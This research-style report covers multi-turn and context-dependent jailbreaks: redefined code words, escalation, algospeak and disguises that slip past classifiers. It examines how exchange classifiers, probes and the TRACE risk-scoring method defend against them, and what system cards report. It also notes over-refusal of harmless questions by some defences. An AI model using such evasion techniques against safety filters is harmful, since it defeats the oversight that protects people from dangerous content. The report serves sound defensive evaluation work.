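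If *ρ* = 0.8, *Δ* = 3, *ε* = 0.5 and *L* = 0, the limit is 31 percent of *B*. If *ε* rises to 1.5, the limit equals *B*, so the formula no longer guarantees any benefit. Literal examples can therefore protect against context-dependent requests if the model treats "open the lamp" much as it treats "open the door", but the formula can't establish whether a given model does so.

The experiments don't settle the question for redefined words either. Multi-turn attacks combine persistence, earlier concessions, gradual escalation and context-dependent requests, and TRACE may have helped with only some of these elements. One of the seven attacks still succeeded 76.7 percent of the time against Qwen3.5-9B. TRACE does show that training on single literal requests can make a model much safer in conversations.

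### An experiment on redefined words

None of these studies isolates redefined meanings. An experiment could do so by following the retraining design of Klerings and colleagues, training a version of the same pretrained model on each of several equal-sized sets of safety examples. All versions would receive the same literal requests and general instruction data, and would differ only in the additional examples. The table shows what each version should do with the lamp question if the literal-coverage explanation is right.

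| Additional safety examples | "Lamp" means the forbidden door | "Lamp" means the permitted window |
|---|---|---|
| More literal requests | answer | answer |
| Literal requests after several unrelated turns | answer | answer |
| Harmful redefinitions only | refuse | refuse |
| Matched harmful and harmless redefinitions | refuse | answer |

The unrelated turns control for conversation length, so a benefit from redefinitions can't come merely from practice with long inputs. The harmful redefinitions without harmless counterparts show whether a model learns to treat every redefinition as harmful. If the version with more literal requests already refused only when "lamp" meant the door, the literal-coverage explanation would be wrong for that model. If even training on the matched examples failed, the problem would more likely be understanding the redefinition or connecting its meaning to refusal.

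The researchers would have to keep some words out of the training data and use them only in the test. Otherwise a model could memorise that "lamp" is suspicious. They would also have to assign harmful and harmless meanings to innocent words at random, so that no word predicts the correct reply. They would ask separately what "lamp" refers to, to identify cases where the model hadn't understood the redefinition. They would count refusals, literal answers and harmful compliance separately. Since varied grammar made commands less safe, the test should also include literal requests.

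Training each version once with a standard objective and once with TRACE would show whether a better objective can replace missing examples. With 400 test conversations for each meaning, the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference between two versions would extend at most about 7 percentage points in either direction. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

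Researchers could then test the same models, without further training, on other forms of context-dependent request, such as those that rely on pronouns, stated purposes or scattered fragments. If training on redefinitions also improved refusals of these requests, a modest number of matched conversations might protect against many kinds of context-dependent harm. Otherwise, developers would have to cover each form separately, as Klerings and colleagues did with grammar.

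## Tests of deployed models and the filters around them

Companies that offer chat assistants usually supplement the model's refusals with filters, which are classifiers that read the model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. A filter can catch harm that the model misses, but only if it reads enough of the conversation.

### Why one text is not enough

A filter that reads only the user's last message receives the same question about opening the lamp whether "lamp" means the forbidden door or the permitted window. It should block the question about the door and allow the one about the window, but a filter that always gives the same text the same label will get one of them wrong, regardless of its size or training data.

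Adding chance to the decision doesn't solve the problem. If the filter blocks the message with probability *p*, it catches a share *p* of the harmful cases and wrongly blocks the same share of the harmless ones. It labels both members of a matched pair correctly with probability

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 25 percent. A filter that reads only the model's reply has the same weakness.

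A filter can have high overall accuracy and still miss every harmful message. If one in 1,000 identical messages is harmful, a filter that allows them all is 99.9 percent accurate.

The problem also arises in messages between people. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which context changed 38.3 percent of human judgments. In another study it cites, a classifier caught 60.1 percent of abuse directed at people's identity overall, but only 25.3 percent when the abuse depended on earlier messages.

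### A filter that reads the exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters made by fine-tuning language models on synthetic examples based on written rules about forbidden content. An earlier version used one classifier to check the user's input and a smaller one to check only the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in this version. Attackers could spread harmful content through otherwise harmless input, and a harmful reply could look innocent to the output classifier because it didn't have the input.

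Their remedy was an exchange classifier, a filter that evaluates the model's output together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the reply along with everything before it, and it can stop the reply at any point. Cunningham and colleagues applied a classifier they had trained on inputs to the replies as well, without special training for this use.

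They compared the systems by paying outside testers to try to break them. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a single method to get detailed answers to all of them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows the results for four systems, of which the last three read the exchange. The cost column shows how much computing each system needs, with the oldest system set at 100.

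| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative cost | Real user requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

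The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older system. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported needing 27 hours on average to find one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally robust and successful attacks turned up at random, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three systems that read the exchange are combined, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000 for the other system. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. But between some of the tests, Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards,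 half of the questions and the model behind the filters.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of context either, because some of the improvement may come from using a larger model. The older system used a smaller model to read the output, while the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the whole exchange, which is why it cost 50 percent more. Giving the same Haiku model only the output would have shown how much the context added.

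An attack that gets past a filter may still make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. They think this large difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### How the later versions became cheaper

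Most conversations are plainly harmless, so checking all of them with a large classifier wastes computing power. In the two-stage version, a small exchange classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. It costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about a tenth of the traffic, so the average cost per exchange, in units of the larger classifier's cost, is roughly

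1/3 + 1/10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for about 77 percent of that. Newer base models and more efficient software further reduced the compute needed, to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier uses.

In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier. It reads the hidden states that the protected model has already computed while writing its reply, so it adds almost no cost. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

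final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination worked better than either part alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier tests. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did, which suggests that the probe picks up signals the other classifiers miss.

Training such a probe involves a version of the matched-pair problem. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text, after which only one becomes harmful. Each has a single label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position *t* in the text a weight

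*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ₛ),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's score at that position, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions *s*. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights would be 0.2 and 99.8 percent. The probe can then treat the beginning as harmless without a penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still carries a large penalty.

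Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no attack that got answers to all eight questions. They had found none for the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the reward programme found at least one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final version flagged 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000, in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few users ask about anything close to these weapons, so the overall rate could be low even if many harmless biology or chemistry requests were flagged. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did. A later product also had false alarms of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that made Claude Fable 5 hand biology questions to a less capable model about 85 percent less often. Before the update,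 the questions handed over included everyday ones, such as what a lab result means.

### Detectors that read the dialogue and still fail

A filter that receives the context may still not use it. *Calling the Bluff* tests this with 60 matched pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English. In one dialogue of each pair, the earlier turns report or oppose a harmful activity, and in the other they endorse it or recruit people for it.

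Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested several small detectors. Some of them predict a dialogue's topic first, then signs of harm, then severity, then type of harm. The table shows four of the seven versions, all of which read the full dialogue. The numbers are counts out of 60. The last column is the number of pairs in which the detector flagged the harmless dialogue and passed the harmful one, and it can be calculated from the other three columns.

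| Detector | Harmful dialogues flagged | Harmless dialogues flagged | Both labelled correctly | Both labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 23 | 33 | 2 | 12 |
| Same predictions made in parallel | 28 | 33 | 0 | 5 |
| Without the sequence of predictions | 35 | 43 | 0 | 8 |
| With the sequence, later version | 32 | 40 | 1 | 9 |

The plain baseline did best, with 2 correct pairs, or 3.3 percent. Independent coin tosses would average 15 correct pairs. The detectors scored so far below chance because they usually gave both dialogues in a pair the same label, and when they gave different labels, they were nearly always wrong. All seven versions flagged a larger share of the harmless dialogues (55 to 72 percent) than of the harmful ones.

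One possible reason is that people who report or condemn an activity tend to name it. The harmless dialogues may therefore have contained more alarming words than the harmful ones, in which a recruiter had reason to be vague.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues wrote and labelled the pairs themselves, without an independent check, and several pairs share material. Some labels may be debatable. But a detector that gives both dialogues in a pair the same label is wrong about at least one of them unless the two are equally harmful. Labelling mistakes could therefore explain the result only if most of the pairs lacked the intended contrast.

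The detectors did much better on a separate set of 1,000 ordinary dialogues. The plain baseline scored 0.85 out of 1 for identifying the type of harm, and the best version with the sequence scored 0.91. A detector can score well on this task by recognising the subject, without judging whether the dialogue is harmful, because even a harmless dialogue about gambling belongs to the gambling category in this dataset.

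These are research models that judge chats between people, and the main version has about 100 million parameters. Anthropic's exchange classifiers are far more capable and may distinguish such pairs well. Cunningham and colleagues did not test them on matched pairs, so the low refusal rate and the small number of vulnerabilities don't show whether they do.

### Detecting coded language without decoding it

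Research on social media moderation distinguishes detecting a coded message from understanding it. Some users replace sensitive words with coded ones to avoid automatic moderation, a practice known as algospeak. Many of these codes are widely used, unlike the private meaning of "lamp" in the text adventure, so a model may know them from its training data.

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two trained annotators mark the coded expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a post contained coded language 78.5 percent of the time, but it located only 48.3 percent of the coded expressions. A prompt that described a broad range of ways to encode meaning raised these figures to 84.3 and 62.3 percent, but it also led the model to mark more expressions wrongly. Two prompts based on older, narrower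 lists did slightly worse than the plain prompt, perhaps because they drew attention away from forms not on those lists. The task was to find coded language, which is often harmless, so the figures don't measure how well a model would detect harm.

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured detection and understanding separately. They disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, changing up to about half the words. Seven language models then judged whether each statement was misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words.

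When code words replaced the original ones, all seven models lost the ability to reconstruct most of the original words before they stopped detecting most of the misinformation. The researchers estimated that the models failed at reconstruction after about one replacement but kept flagging most of the statements until there were about two to four. With one other kind of disguise, three of the models showed the reverse pattern. They could still reconstruct most of the words at the heaviest level tested but no longer flagged most of the statements after three or four changes.

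A model can detect misinformation without decoding every word because the rest of the sentence often reveals it. The reconstruction test was also strict, since an answer had to match the original word almost exactly and a good synonym would probably have failed. The reverse pattern, in which the models could recover the words when asked but apparently didn't use them when judging the statement, is closer to a failure of refusal. These thresholds come from curves fitted to only 20 base sentences, and some fit poorly, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

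A filter that detects odd wording without decoding it might block both the door and the window versions of the lamp question. One that can decode the word but doesn't do so while judging the message would allow both.

### Scoring the course of a conversation

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model work out what a conversation is leading to before it replies. Their method is part of the model, not a separate filter. It is called *TRACE* but is unrelated to the training objective of that name described earlier.

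Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then writes a harmless and a harmful interpretation of what the user wants and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. It uses these ratings to set a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers normally, answers cautiously or declines. In the text adventure, the model might note that the player asked about the caretaker's keys after announcing that she means to get through the door, and compare the possibility that she wants the keys for that purpose with the possibility that she is curious about his routine.

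Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on material from 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 conversations on ordinary subjects and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. They then used reinforcement learning, penalizing the model twice as much for a risk score one point too low as for one a point too high. The table gives average percentages for seven kinds of multi-turn attack and two sets of harmless questions.

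| Defence for Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to dialogues | 55.1 | 90.3 |
| STAIR, which reasons about safety | 31.4 | 53.1 |
| TRACE, supervised training only | 29.0 | 90.1 |
| TRACE, with reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 93.3 |

Even a version of Llama Guard adapted to dialogues stopped only some of the attacks, which again shows that access to earlier turns isn't enough. STAIR stopped more of them but refused or only partly answered nearly half of the harmless questions. TRACE did better on both measures, and two kinds of attack absent from its training data each succeeded at most 20 percent of the time. The same method lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 77.0 to 13.8 percent.

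The model also noted signs of manipulation more often as the attacks progressed, from 4 percent of first turns to 85 percent of seventh turns. By then, it declined 76 percent of the time. It noted almost no signs of manipulation at any point in harmless conversations.

That contrast is less convincing than it looks, because attacks differ from harmless conversations in style and subject as well as purpose. The 600 sensitive conversations partly address this by building gradually to a request that sounds alarming but is harmless, so escalation alone doesn't predict the right answer. But each final request is harmless by itself, and the two tests of over-refusal use single questions. None of these results show whether the model would answer a question after a harmless opening and decline the same question after a harmful one. The matched dialogues in MTMCS-Bench come closest to testing that.

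The list of signs might also miss context-dependent requests that involve no manipulation, such as when a person mentions distress and later asks for a dangerous fact. Comparing two interpretations could still help in that case, but the attacks used in the evaluation wouldn't show whether it does.

TRACE has a running cost as well. The model writes about 250 extra tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 520 during attacks.

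### What developers report about their models

Many of the safety tests in developers' system cards now involve several turns. Some test the model alone, and others test it with added safety instructions or filters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes close to covering context-dependent requests. It uses difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can. The model has to recognise the danger and calm the situation. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on every set of these conversations. OpenAI also ran the test with an added safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations, so the context that makes a message harmful can lie outside the current conversation.

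A model could score higher on these conversations because it understands them better or because it is more cautious. OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors on a separate set, which makes general caution a less likely explanation. However, those requests weren't paired with the ambiguous conversations.

OpenAI tested how well Astra resists deliberate attacks without the filters used in OpenAI's products. In the multi-turn version, an automated attacker reads each reply and adjusts its approach. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. As with the ten-attempt scores in *Mood Matters*, rare failures weigh more heavily as *n* grows, so scores are comparable only at the same number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers differed considerably from those used in its training. OpenAI's *Path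 to Astra* reports that it refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this gain to new training. As with the attacks on TRACE, it is unclear how many of these requests were harmful only in context.

Anthropic's recent results show that a model's performance on single messages can change independently of its performance in conversations. Claude Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests but about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to most single harmful requests and behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. When Opus 5 gave advice on reducing the harm of something risky that a user might do anyway, its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic considered desirable.

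Both models handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. For Opus 5, the improvement appeared in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. This is consistent with the effect of the reminder that Fu and colleagues added. A score from a test without the system prompt can therefore understate the safety of the website. A company that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get the same protection.

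Anthropic also releases the same model with and without certain filters. Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card. The multi-turn results for Mythos 5.1 therefore describe the model without those classifiers. Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak is about Fable 5.1, so it covers the model and its filters together.

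A filter helps most when it catches the cases that the model misses. If the model answers 10 percent of harmful requests and the filter independently misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get through. If both miss the same requests, the full 10 percent get through. Context-dependent requests could easily produce this overlap, since a model and a filter trained on similar literal examples may both miss them. The title of Karne's paper, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points to the same problem.

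SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a weakness in the model that its filters had concealed. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the model with different safeguards switched on. The requests concerned ways around biological screening, so they were not specifically context-dependent. With all the safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the separate biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete product would have missed the weakness, because it would have shown perfect refusal both before and after the update.
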